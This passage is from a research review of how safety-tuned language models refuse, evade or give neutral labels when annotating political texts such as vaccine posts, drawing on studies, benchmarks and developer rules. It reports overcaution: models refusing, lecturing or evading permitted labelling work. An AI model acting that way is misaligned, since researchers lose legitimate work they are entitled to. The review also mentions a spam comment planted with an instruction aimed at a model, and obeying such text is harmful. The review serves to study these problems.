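# Refusals and evasion by safety-tuned language models when labelling controversial political content

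## What does it mean for a language model to refuse to label a text?

Annotating, or labelling, a text means assigning it to one of a set of categories fixed in advance. Social scientists use annotation to turn speeches, news stories or social media posts into data they can count. Research assistants and paid crowdworkers used to do most of this work by hand. Since 2023 researchers have increasingly given it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can follow written instructions without first training on labelled examples. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 2,143 papers from leading journals and found 27 that used a language model as a measuring instrument. In 25 of those the model annotated data, usually for the paper's main analysis.

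Developers train language models to avoid harmful, offensive or controversial output. This safety tuning, or guard-rail tuning, can interfere with annotation. A researcher who asks a model to label a post about vaccines may get an apology, or a label that avoids the dispute. Here, a refusal is an output that declines the labelling task instead of giving a category, and an evasion is an output that appears to do the task but avoids committing to an answer.

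### From a post to a percentage

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 posts about vaccine mandates oppose the mandates. One post, invented for this example, reads, "Our governor just ordered the shot for every nurse in the state. Our bodies are not state property. Vote him out."

The researcher first writes a codebook that defines the categories and sets the rules for applying them. Here the categories are FOR, AGAINST and NEITHER, and they record stance, which is the position a text takes towards a named target. The label depends on the target chosen. The post attacks the vaccine mandate, but a nurse who gladly took the vaccine could have written it. It belongs under AGAINST if the target is the mandate, and probably under NEITHER if the target is the vaccine. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, describe a real case where the label also depends on the researcher's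 definitions. One American project that counts protests includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while another coding scheme excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. They recommend giving each category an exact label, a short definition, notes on what does and does not belong, and where possible examples of both.

The codebook then goes into a prompt, the written input to the model. Most systems split the prompt in two, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends putting the task and answer format in the "system prompt" and the text to be labelled in the "user prompt". The details of the instructions make a modest difference. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared many versions of the same prompts and found that explicit classification rules were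 associated with the largest gain in agreement with human labels, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The model returns text, and a program searches it for the name of a category. For the post about nurses, a good model writes AGAINST. To check the model, people label a sample of the posts, and the researcher treats these "gold labels" as correct. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, gives 20 to 30 texts per category as the practical minimum. He also warns against relying on accuracy alone, because if 90% of the texts belong to one category, a model that puts every text there scores 90%. If the model passes the check, the researcher computes the statistic. With 4,100 of the 10,000 posts labelled AGAINST, the estimated prevalence of opposition (its share of the collection) is 41%.

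The 41% may measure opposition to mandates or something else, depending on the labels' measurement validity, the degree to which they capture the concept the researcher means to measure. A model might ignore the codebook's narrow definition and apply a looser notion of "anti-vaccine talk" picked up in training. Researchers usually use agreement with gold labels as evidence of validity, but Desai and colleagues list other kinds, such as whether the distribution of labels looks plausible and whether the labels track a neighbouring concept by mistake. For 8 of the 50 measurement tasks they examined, the papers reported no validation. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that even a model with 95% accuracy can badly bias a study's estimates if its errors are related to the variables under study.

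### What can come back

The researcher may get AGAINST or other kinds of output for the post. The examples below are invented, but each kind occurs in practice.

| Kind of output | What the program receives | What enters the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Valid label | "AGAINST" | AGAINST |
| Explicit refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't classify this post for you." | Nothing, if the program works properly |
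| Lecture without a label | "People hold sincere views on vaccine requirements. It is important to consult reliable medical sources." | Nothing |
| Label with a disclaimer | "AGAINST. Please note that vaccines are safe and that this label is no judgement of the author." | AGAINST |
| Neutral label | "NEITHER" | NEITHER, which is wrong |
| Formatting error | "Anti-mandate" | Nothing, although the answer is right |
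| Blocked request | An error code | Nothing |

An unusable output is one that the program cannot match to a category. It may be a refusal, a lecture, a formatting error or a blocked request, so researchers can learn little about safety tuning from a count of unusable outputs until someone reads them. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from 2023 models. Google's PaLM 2 refused to label how a news headline framed its subject, replying that it was unable to help, "as I'm only a language model". Two other failures were not refusals. On a five-point sentiment task, PaLM 2 answered "negative" when the available negative categories were "very negative" and "somewhat negative". The small open model Falcon-7B, asked about the relation between two tweets, answered "Mike Pence is a hypocrite."

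A neutral label is hard to recognise as a refusal because the program accepts it as a valid answer. A model that answers NEITHER may be evading the question or may have misread the sentence about state property, and the label alone doesn't show which. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of political censorship by chatbots, similarly uses one procedure to find open refusals and another to find answers that leave out information without saying so. Researchers need many texts with gold labels to establish whether models have a neutrality bias, which is a tendency to systematically choose the neutral label for texts that take a side.

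Companies that sell access to models often run filters over the input, and a filter can block a request before the model produces a word. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that blocked requests to GPT-5 returned the error "Invalid prompt: we've limited access to this content for safety reasons", while those to the Chinese model DeepSeek returned "Content Exists Risk". The older GPT-4.1 declined only in ordinary sentences. Filters can also be erratic. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study of a guessing game, two of six providers rejected batches of ordinary encyclopedia text. The error applied to the whole batch and didn't identify the offending passage, and for one provider the researchers needed 105 further requests to find the triggers. A social scientist who puts hundreds of posts into one request to save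 money could therefore get no labels for any of them if one post triggers the filter.

When a model gives no usable label, the researchers' own rules determine what is recorded. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, asked models whether posts from the network Bluesky were rude, intolerant or threatening. Microsoft's filter blocked 136, 130 and 255 posts in the three tests when the model was GPT-5, while Google's filter blocked a single post for Gemini. The researchers counted every blocked post as a "yes", reasoning that the filter targeted much the same content as their tests. That is defensible for threats, but it would make no sense for stance, since a block doesn't show which side a post is on. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) instead labelled unreadable outputs "not offensive" or "not polite".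 In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a request that returned an error left a missing label, which removed the whole conversation thread from the analysis. An output with no answer can therefore enter a dataset as a yes, a no or a gap. Most readers would never know which, because only 4 of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed reported how they extracted labels from the model's text.

Extracting labels carelessly from a model's output can even turn a refusal into a label. Halterman and Keith take the first valid label in the output, while Atreja and colleagues accept an output if it contains exactly one valid label. Both rules are sensible, and the models Halterman and Keith tested nearly always began with a valid label. But a program that applied either rule, ignoring case, to the explicit refusal in the table would find the word "for" and record the post as supporting mandates.

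### Where refusal begins

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, set out to sort ChatGPT's responses into two piles, compliance and refusal. Their 1,706 prompts included questions from the website Quora, many of them provocative, and requests for poems about American political figures. After reading more than 2,000 responses they gave up on a clean division and described a continuum. They ended with these kinds of non-compliance:

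| Kind | What ChatGPT did | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Declined outright | 346 |
| Redirected | Answered a related but more acceptable question | 215 |
| Contradicted | Disputed an assumption in the prompt | 61 |
| Disclaimed | Disavowed the answer it then gave | 21 |
| Counselled | Urged the user towards some ethical or safety consideration | 3 |

The other 1,060 responses complied. Reuter and Schulze set aside 12 more in which ChatGPT asked for further information and stopped, and 3 that were incoherent. To train a classifier, they then combined all five kinds under the label "refused". ChatGPT refused 38% of the prompts by that definition, and 20% if only outright rejections count. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares refusal rates from two studies without checking the definitions can easily be off by a factor of two.

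Whether an answer with a disclaimer counts as a refusal depends largely on the purpose of the classification. Reuter and Schulze count such answers as refusals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts them in a middle category, "partial refusal". They are hardly a problem for annotation, since they still contain a label.

The taxonomy in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles this better because it separates what a model does from what it says about it. It draws on pragmatics, the study of how people use language to act on one another, and codes each response in three layers. The action layer records whether the response delivers the requested output fully, partly or not at all, whatever the model says. For responses that do not deliver, the rationale layer records the reason given. Applied to the post about nurses, "I can't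 help with that" would be a bare refusal. "I lack the context to judge this" appeals to capacity, "my guidelines don't allow me to classify political views" to policy, and "sorting people by their medical choices is wrong" to ethics. The realization layer records whether the wording makes the refusal explicit or leaves it implicit, and whether it includes an apology, a criticism of the request or an offer of something else. The lecture in the table above would count as an implicit refusal.

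Coders can apply the scheme consistently. After practising on other responses in three rounds, two of the researchers independently coded 100 responses. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 1.0 for action, 1.0 for rationale and an average of 0.953 for features of wording. GPT-5.5, using the same codebook, reached 0.857 for action and 0.860 for rationale against the humans' final labels. It did worse on some finer features, such as suggestions that the user ought to do something better (0.585). GPT-5.5's labels are good enough to count refusals across thousands of outputs, but probably not to study their tone without human checks.

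Li and colleagues ran the scheme on 3,200 responses from 16 models and found that 77% were non-compliant. That figure doesn't measure how often models refuse to annotate, because all 200 prompts were harmful requests. GPT-5.5's refusal to classify responses in 0.5% of cases is more relevant, because its task was purely to annotate text that another model had written.

### Three requests that sound alike

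A researcher could ask a model for three different things about the same subject: an opinion ("What is your view of vaccines?"), a label ("What view does this post express?"), and a fact about a population ("Which party's supporters hold this view more often?").

These questions call for different evidence, and a model may have good reason to decline one and none to decline another. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on when models should withhold an answer, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) hold that a system should abstain when someone asks for its personal opinions. On that view, a model should not give its own view of vaccines. It can answer the labelling question from the post and the codebook without endorsing anything. The answer to the question about parties is in opinion surveys and cannot be found in a single post. Törnberg's example of an issue that models may refuse to annotate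 is the link between resistance to COVID-19 vaccines and one American party, which is closer to the question about parties than to labelling a single post.

Findings about one type of request therefore can't be assumed to hold for the others without testing. A model that declines to say how it would vote may still label campaign posts. Loosely worded prompts can also make the type of request unclear. "Is this post right about mandates?" looks like an annotation task but calls for the model's opinion, and "Is this post misinformation?" requires both interpreting the text and making a judgement about the world.

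### When declining is the right answer

Some texts do not contain enough information to label. If a post read only "Well, here we go again with the mandate", careful human coders might disagree or give up. A model that replied "I can't tell" would be right, and its reply should not count as a refusal. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain when they should, treats abstention as the desired response to questions that have no answer or cannot be answered directly.

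Wen and colleagues score a request *x* and a possible response *y* on three scales from 0 to 1: *a*(*x*), how answerable the request is; *c*(*x*, *y*), how confident the model is in the response; and *h*, how well the request and the response fit human values. The system should abstain fully if any score is 0 and answer if all are 1. In between, the designer decides how to weigh them. For "here we go again", *a* is low and abstention is justified. Safety tuning creates cases like the post about nurses, where *a* is high and a capable model should have high *c*, so only a low *h* can account for the missing label.

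A model's refusal to label a text can look identical to an inability to label it. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) documents that in 2023 ChatGPT declined to say whether an Arabic sentence was hate speech, saying it was "an English language model", and declined a French one on similar grounds. ChatGPT could read both languages, so the stated reason is poor evidence of the real one. Human labels are a better guide. If several coders independently label a text AGAINST, the text held enough information and the answer "I can't tell" was not justified.

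Codebooks often make it harder to distinguish a refusal from a label. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) uses "neutral" for texts that have no discernible stance, are unrelated to the target, merely report information or are too ambiguous to label. A model that chooses "neutral" might be describing the text or declining to label it. A "cannot tell" category would at least separate these two cases.

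Declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety also overlap inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the internal activity of open models in the two cases and found much shared structure, with a sharp separation only in the final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which also included ambiguous questions, found partly shared patterns too. Neither study used labelling tasks, so they provide only indirect evidence about annotation. If the overlap extends to labelling, training a model to stop refusing controversial posts could also make it more likely to guess at posts that nobody could label.

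## Why would safety tuning make a model decline to label words it did not write?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. The model learns to refuse only in later training. Before that, given the post about nurses, it might simply add another angry sentence.

### How developers train a model to refuse

Developers usually start by collecting conversations in which someone asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. They mix these with ordinary requests that the assistant answers, and train the model to imitate the replies. They also have to choose whether a refusal should be a bare statement ("I can't help with that"), a rationale that explains the harm, or both. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on each version and compared their responses to harmful requests and to harmless ones that only looked harmful.

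Next, people or another model pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If a refusal scores 2 and a compliant answer scores 0.5, raters should prefer the refusal in about 82% of comparisons. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If raters dislike risky answers more than needless refusals, the model will refuse too much.

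Some developers also write their standards down. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and compares replies using a list of written principles, which replaces some of the human rating. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first "constitution" in 2023. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes the company as saying that the content of the newer version "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

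### How a rule about writing spreads to reading

Training rewards replies, and a model can arrive at the right reply for the wrong reason. Consider three invented prompts:

| Prompt | Hostile words in the prompt? | Asks for hostile text? | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a post calling vaccine doctors murderers." | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| "Write a post about spring gardening." | No | No | Write it |
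| "Is this post for or against vaccines? 'Vaccine doctors are murderers.'" | Yes | No | AGAINST |

A model will handle the first two prompts correctly whether it has learned to refuse requests for hostile text or to refuse whenever hostile words appear. Only the labelling prompt distinguishes these rules, so if the training data contain few prompts like it, training does little to correct the second, cruder rule. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledges more generally in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in situations that differ from training.

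Research on models' internal activity makes this explanation plausible. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) summarises earlier work that describes refusal as depending on a single direction in that activity. The model encodes this direction separately from its assessment of harm, and rephrasing a request can shift it even when the content stays the same. A model could therefore represent a labelling request as harmless and still refuse it.

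Models also refuse labelling tasks. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive a text is. Refusals averaged 1.4% on the logic task and 14.7% on the offensiveness task. The prompts asked the model to answer as a member of some social group, which raised refusal rates. But even without a group, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 refused about 75% of the offensiveness prompts, compared with 87% with one.

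A political post may trigger a refusal through its topic as well as through hostile language. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues quote one refusal made on the grounds that "it is not appropriate to make subjective judgments about content", which would apply equally to a text with no offensive words. Safety tuning often teaches models not to give opinions on disputed matters, and a request to call something offensive resembles a request for an opinion.

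Newer models seem to respond more to what the user actually wants. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases the refusal disappeared, so the topic alone can't have caused those refusals. A stance label is more like an explanation than a set of instructions, so I expect current models to label most hostile posts. However, the experiment didn't include labelling.

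### Using a statement and mentioning it

Someone who writes "the vaccine alters your DNA" is making that claim, while someone who writes "stop telling people the vaccine alters your DNA" is mentioning it in order to reject it. A researcher who pastes either post into a prompt for labelling is also only mentioning it, without asserting anything it says. A model will give a wrong label if it mistakes the rebuttal for the claim, and it may refuse if it treats the researcher as the person making the claim.

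Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models can tell claims from rebuttals. They used pairs of texts, one making a hateful or misleading statement and the other disputing it. The paired texts tend to share wording, and the longest run of words in common averaged 3.4 words across 1,826 pairs. GPT-4 mistook 23% of the texts disputing misinformation for texts asserting it. When asked whether a text was misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10% of the rebuttals and GPT-3.5 flagged 22%.

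GPT-4 was more likely to flag a rebuttal of hate or misinformation as harmful when it had mistaken the rebuttal for a use of the offending words rather than a mention of them. It flagged 16% of the rebuttals it had misread this way, compared with 5% of those it had read correctly. Prompts that taught the distinction between use and mention reduced the errors.

These errors were all wrong labels. The models could not refuse, because Gligorić and colleagues limited each answer to one token (a word or part of a word), either A or B. Safety tuning probably didn't cause the confusion. A version of GPT-3.5 without training on human feedback flagged 26% of the misinformation rebuttals, compared with 22% for the version with it. The versions may differ in other respects, so this is only suggestive. Still, a researcher who finds pro-vaccine rebuttals labelled AGAINST should suspect that the model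 misread them before suspecting safety tuning.

### Tests for over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Paul Röttger and colleagues built the first test suite for it, XSTest, in 2023. It contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, including a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts, without which a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. In 2024 other researchers used language models to generate two larger suites, PHTest with 3,260 prompts and OR-Bench with 80,000.

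In August 2026 Jordan ran 7,664 prompts from ten public suites on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The classic over-refusal suites were close to saturated, meaning that the models refused too few safe prompts for the tests to show much difference between them. The pool also included newer suites from 2025, such as EVOREFUSE and FalseReject, and FalseReject still showed differences between models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still uses older suites to measure over-refusal, with 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench.

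These tests can catch some evasion as well as open refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* counts both direct and indirect refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, human evaluators counted a reply as a refusal if it "appears superficially helpful but ultimately withholds the core information requested".

A model could do well on all of these suites and still refuse to annotate. Most research on over-refusal uses open-ended chat questions, so Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues chose classification tasks instead.

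Refusals also vary from one attempt to the next. Jordan took the prompts a model had refused, set aside the truly harmful ones, and sent each of the rest four more times. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts drew a refusal on only some attempts. A researcher who asks a model to label each post only once can't tell whether it would supply a missing label on a second try.

### Refusals from the model and from the filters around it

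Some refusals do not result from how the developer trained the model. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a 2025 study of political censorship, distinguishes three kinds of refusal by their probable source. It covers 14 models' responses to requests for information about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages.

| Kind of refusal | Probable source | How the study detected it | Where it appeared |
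|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A filter blocks the request or the reply | A moderation error instead of an answer | DeepSeek and Gemini |
| Canned | A filter substitutes a prewritten message | The same text in reply to many different prompts | GigaChat, YandexGPT and, rarely, Wenxiaoyan |
| Generated | The model's own training | Another model reads the reply and calls it a refusal | All models |

A researcher can observe an error directly, because the provider's interface returns it, but has to infer that a refusal is canned. Repeated text is good evidence of a canned refusal when every prompt asks about a different politician. It is weaker evidence in annotation, because valid labels repeat too, and a model set to give its most likely answer could generate the same apology hundreds of times without a filter.

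The remaining refusals are generated ones, which have to be identified by reading the responses. This study used a model to do that, and at least one of its classifications was odd. It marked as a refusal Gemini's reply that there were two prominent men named Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. Some generated refusals may also reflect a real lack of information about the person.

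Filter settings can considerably affect how often a model refuses. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Gemini refused clearly more often with its adjustable filters at the default level than with them off, and most often for figures from the United States and other developed countries. The two sets of results come from different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not account for the whole difference. Programmers can change this setting, but users of the ordinary app can't.

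A product's name doesn't reveal which safeguards the provider has added around the model. According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safety measures for dual-use capabilities, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Those measures don't target political content, but they show that one model can refuse different things in different products. Researchers can rule out a provider's filter by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Any refusal must then come from the model, the prompt or software they installed themselves.

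### The user's identity and the model's role

Models can also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5. Most conversations opened with a short biography of the user, followed by a sensitive request. ChatGPT wrote five biographies for each group: liberals and conservatives, men and women, three age bands, four ethnic groups, and fans of every National Football League team. GPT-4o then classified each response as a refusal or not.

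GPT-3.5 refused more often when a request clashed with the user's stated politics:

| Position the user asks for | Refusals to conservative users | Refusals to liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal | 68% | 40% |

The percentages are high partly because Li, Chen and Saphra kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for at least one, but not all, of 22 trial biographies. The differences between the percentages are therefore more informative than how high they are. Stated politics made no significant difference to how often the model refused requests for dangerous or illegal information, so a conservative or liberal biography didn't make it more cautious about everything.

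GPT-3.5 refused users who presented themselves as Asian-American more often than users from other ethnic groups on every type of request, and it refused women more often than men when they asked for dangerous or illegal information. To test whether the model was inferring users' politics, the researchers correlated each user's pattern of refusals with the average patterns for conservatives and liberals, then subtracted the liberal correlation from the conservative one. A higher score means that the model treated the user more like a conservative. Among football fans, this score rose with the share of Republicans in the team's fan base (a correlation of 0.42).

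I wouldn't read much into the results for particular groups, since five biographies written by ChatGPT mostly reflect its stereotypes. When the researchers compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, refusals of dangerous requests differed significantly between the sets, but refusals of political requests did not. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and the political requests called for arguments and policy proposals, not labels.

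Social scientists often assign the model a role, such as "You are an expert coder of political texts" or "Answer as a Republican voter would". Li, Chen and Saphra described the user instead of assigning the model a role, so their result doesn't directly apply to these prompts. But it shows that a sentence irrelevant to the task can change which side's requests a model refuses. If a partisan role had a similar effect on annotation, the model would skip more posts from one side than the other.

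Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues come closer to testing this. They asked models how a member of a given group would classify a text, using 15 groups defined by gender, race, religion or disability. On the offensiveness task, naming a group in the prompt raised refusals from about 9% to 23% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and from almost zero to 13% for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Across all models and tasks, models refused 14.7% of prompts that named "a Black person" and 4.2% of those that named "an able-bodied person".

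The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the group. The study concludes that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. Some of the newest models it tested, such as the largest Qwen 2.5, didn't refuse at all. Wording also made a large difference for some models. Gemma 2 refused 40% of the offensiveness prompts that let it answer freely. These were a third of the prompts, so they must account for nearly all of its 13% refusal rate.

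There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. The program counted any reply that began with "no," as a refusal, although an ordinary answer can also begin that way. And a model that won't say how "a Black person" would rate a text may be declining to stereotype rather than to label. A professional role such as "expert coder" doesn't ask for a stereotype, so the evidence against demographic and partisan roles is stronger than the evidence against role prompts in general.

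### What the developers' written rules require

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in the Model Spec. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to comply when a user supplies a text and asks for help transforming or analysing it, even if the result would ordinarily count as restricted or sensitive content. "Classifying" is one of the listed tasks, along with translating and summarising. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little extra power to do harm, and it lists content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses. In one example, a developer asks whether a comment is spam, and the correct answer is YES even though the comment contains a note telling any language model reading it that it is "definitely not spam".

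The permission covers only material that the user supplies, and the model must not add new disallowed content. The Model Spec restricts content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. A model may therefore sort posts by their stance on vaccine mandates, but it should not write messages that exploit the fears of young women who oppose them.

On politics more broadly, OpenAI tells its models never to refuse a request unless the rules require it, and not to avoid topics in ways that could shut some viewpoints out of public life. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) had already encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions. The Model Spec also makes objectivity a default, but the objective label for a post that opposes mandates is "opposed", not "neutral".

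Anthropic's rules are more general but lead to the same conclusion. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should treat any instructions inside a supplied document as information, not commands. It should generally follow a developer's instructions if they have a plausible legitimate purpose and little potential for harm. A codebook for political posts easily meets that standard. Developers may also assign Claude a persona. Anthropic may give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific issues, including medical advice, and these could affect how it handles texts about vaccines.

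Neither company's rules on handling supplied text call for a refusal here, but a written rule is poor evidence of what a model does. OpenAI states that the Model Spec is a target and that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Training can lag behind the written rules, teach behaviour they forbid, or miss unusual cases. The Model Spec also changes, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a further revision less than two months after the October version. Researchers have begun to test whether models follow their own developers' published specifications, as in *SpecEval* (2025).

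OpenAI also reserves the right to block specific requests with system-level filters, which the Model Spec doesn't govern.

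## Do models refuse to label attitudes to vaccines?

Only tests can show whether models refuse to label posts about vaccines, whatever the developers' rules require. In the February 2024 preprint of his guide to best practice, Törnberg warned that guard-rail tuning can cause trouble in annotation because models may refuse to annotate controversial issues. His example was that resistance to COVID-19 vaccines is more associated with one American party than with the other.

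There is little evidence for that example. The study he cites reports no tests on vaccines and no refusals. In two other studies, models labelled vaccine posts and their labels agreed well with human labels, but neither study counted refusals.

### Where the warning comes from

The citation leads to an earlier preprint. In *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, Törnberg (April 2023) asked GPT-4 to guess the party of American senators from single tweets. He mentions guardrails in passing, as something OpenAI added to stop the chatbot from expressing offensive views. He complains that models, unlike human coders, are "unlikely to admit uncertainty" or to tell the researcher that they are struggling with the task, which is nearly the opposite of the later warning.

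The main text of the journal version, published in September 2024, also reports no test on attitudes to vaccines and no refusals. cssmodels' GitHub page for the study's code describes two appendices. One repeats the analysis on social media users whose party isn't known beforehand, and the other measures how much small changes to the prompt affect the results. The page doesn't describe either as a test of attitudes to vaccines or of refusals.

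The warning also does not come from the how-to guide that Törnberg wrote in between, *How to use Large Language Models for Text Analysis* (Törnberg, 2023), which has GPT-4 rate political speeches for populism and never mentions refusals. The nearest thing to one is GPT-4's answer to a sample question about the meaning of life, which opens with "I don't have personal beliefs". That disclaimer is about the model's own opinions, and the question had nothing to do with labelling.

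The version of the best-practice guide published in the journal *Sociologica* in October 2024 no longer includes the vaccine example. Törnberg instead gives the examples of messages with radical political content and tasks that people may find controversial in themselves, such as identifying an author's gender. He writes that a model may give "low-quality responses" or refuse altogether in such cases, and he still cites the study of politicians' parties for this claim.

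He doesn't explain the change. The guide also draws on his own projects and conversations with other researchers, so he may well have seen models refuse such requests. But readers can't learn from the cited study which model refused, what the prompt was, or how often it happened. The vaccine example is best treated as an experienced researcher's remark that still needs testing.

### What GPT-4 did with politicians' tweets

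The party study is still useful evidence about a related task. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) used 250 tweets by Republican senators and 250 by Democratic senators for the American test, all from the two months before the 2020 election. He left out replies, shared posts, tweets with links and tweets shorter than 100 characters. Because each senator's party is on record, he could check every answer without human labels. He compared GPT-4 with three researchers who had doctorates in political science or related subjects, with ten crowdworkers per tweet, and with two conventional classifiers trained on other tweets.

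| Annotator | Correct party |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% |
| Experts, majority vote | 86.0% |
| Crowdworkers, most common answer | 85.4% |
| Experts, average | 83.0% |
| BERT, a smaller language model trained for the task | 80.8% |
| Crowdworkers, average | 80.4% |
| Naive Bayes, a classifier based on word counts | 79.2% |

GPT-4 labelled 467 of the 500 tweets correctly. Törnberg defines accuracy as the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, so GPT-4 refused at most 33. The true number was probably far lower, because some tweets, such as birthday wishes to staff, gave nobody a reliable way to guess the party. He also ran the task in ten other countries, using the two largest parties in each, and GPT-4 was the most accurate automated method in all of them.

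A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on a small subset of texts. In the published guide, Törnberg imagines a dataset in which 10% of the texts describe a minority and the model misclassifies 30% of those. The resulting overall error rate of 3% would look acceptable. Refusals could similarly be concentrated in the few tweets about a sensitive subject.

The prompt also made refusals less likely. It allowed only two answers, the names of the two parties, and told GPT-4 to "just make your best guess" if a message didn't contain enough information. This ruled out lack of information, the most defensible reason for declining. GPT-4 might have declined more often if the prompt had let it say it couldn't tell.

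In his best-practice guide, Törnberg recommends giving the model an "I don't know" option because it reduces random answers. His sample prompt, on misinformation about the 2020 election, offers "Uncertain". A forced choice would make the model guess when a text is unclear. But the "Uncertain" option complicates the study of refusals, because a model can also use it to avoid a sensitive judgement. The researcher then has to work out which of the texts labelled "Uncertain" really were unclear.

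One of the tweets is fairly close to the example in the warning. Its author complained that Wisconsin was running out of intensive-care beds, accused Vice President Pence of holding a "superspreader event" and predicted that Trump's event the next day would be another. GPT-4 correctly identified the author's party, while both conventional classifiers got it wrong. Identifying it takes some knowledge of how the two parties talked about the pandemic. As Törnberg points out, a Republican would be unlikely to describe a Trump rally in those terms.

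So GPT-4 connected an attitude to COVID-19 with a party, at least when identifying an author. The study couldn't have shown whether it would do the same for people who turned down a COVID-19 vaccine, because the American tweets date from September to early November 2020 and the United States didn't authorise its first COVID-19 vaccine until December.

GPT-4 also made general statements about the parties when Törnberg asked it to explain its answers. It had correctly attributed a tweet quoting the Bible to a Republican, and explained that Republicans are "generally more likely to emphasize their religious beliefs". It explained another correct guess, about a tweet for Down Syndrome Awareness Month, partly by the party's opposition to abortion. Törnberg cautions that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact, but even if they are, GPT-4 did not refuse to write the generalisations.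 However, calling a party's supporters religious is less insulting than saying that they resist vaccines, so a model tuned to avoid disparaging groups might make the first statement but refuse to make the second.

### A claim about a party or a label for a post

Another invented post reads, "Nobody is putting that shot in my kids." A model can label it AGAINST from the words alone. The post doesn't mention politics, so to guess the author's party, the model has to rely on an assumption about which party's supporters are more likely to resist vaccines. Törnberg's original example concerns that assumption, not the stance of a post.

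The revised guide distinguishes controversial content from controversial tasks. Labelling the stance of vaccine posts is an ordinary task with controversial content. Guessing a stranger's party from a vaccine post is a task that some people would consider intrusive. A model might refuse to guess because this profiles a person, even if the subject of vaccines alone would not cause a refusal.

Most studies of vaccine attitudes need only the stance of individual posts, so the warning doesn't directly apply to them, even if it is correct. Tests of what chatbots themselves say about vaccine safety don't directly apply to these studies either.

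### GPT-3.5 on Arabic tweets

In an early test of stance labelling, *Potentials of ChatGPT for Annotating Vaccine Related Tweets*, Biswas, Mohsen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5, an older ChatGPT model, to label Arabic tweets posted between January 2020 and January 2022. They drew 300 tweets on each of seven subjects, 2,100 in all, and used a fifth of them to choose the prompts. The labels were "agree", "disagree" and "neutral". For example, on vaccine safety, a tweet that expressed belief in the safety and effectiveness of vaccines counted as "agree", one that doubted either as "disagree", and one without a clear stance as "neutral".

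GPT-3.5 gave the same label as the human annotators for 82.1% of tweets when the prompt contained no examples, 83.9% with one example of each label, and 85.6% with five example tweets. Results varied considerably by subject:

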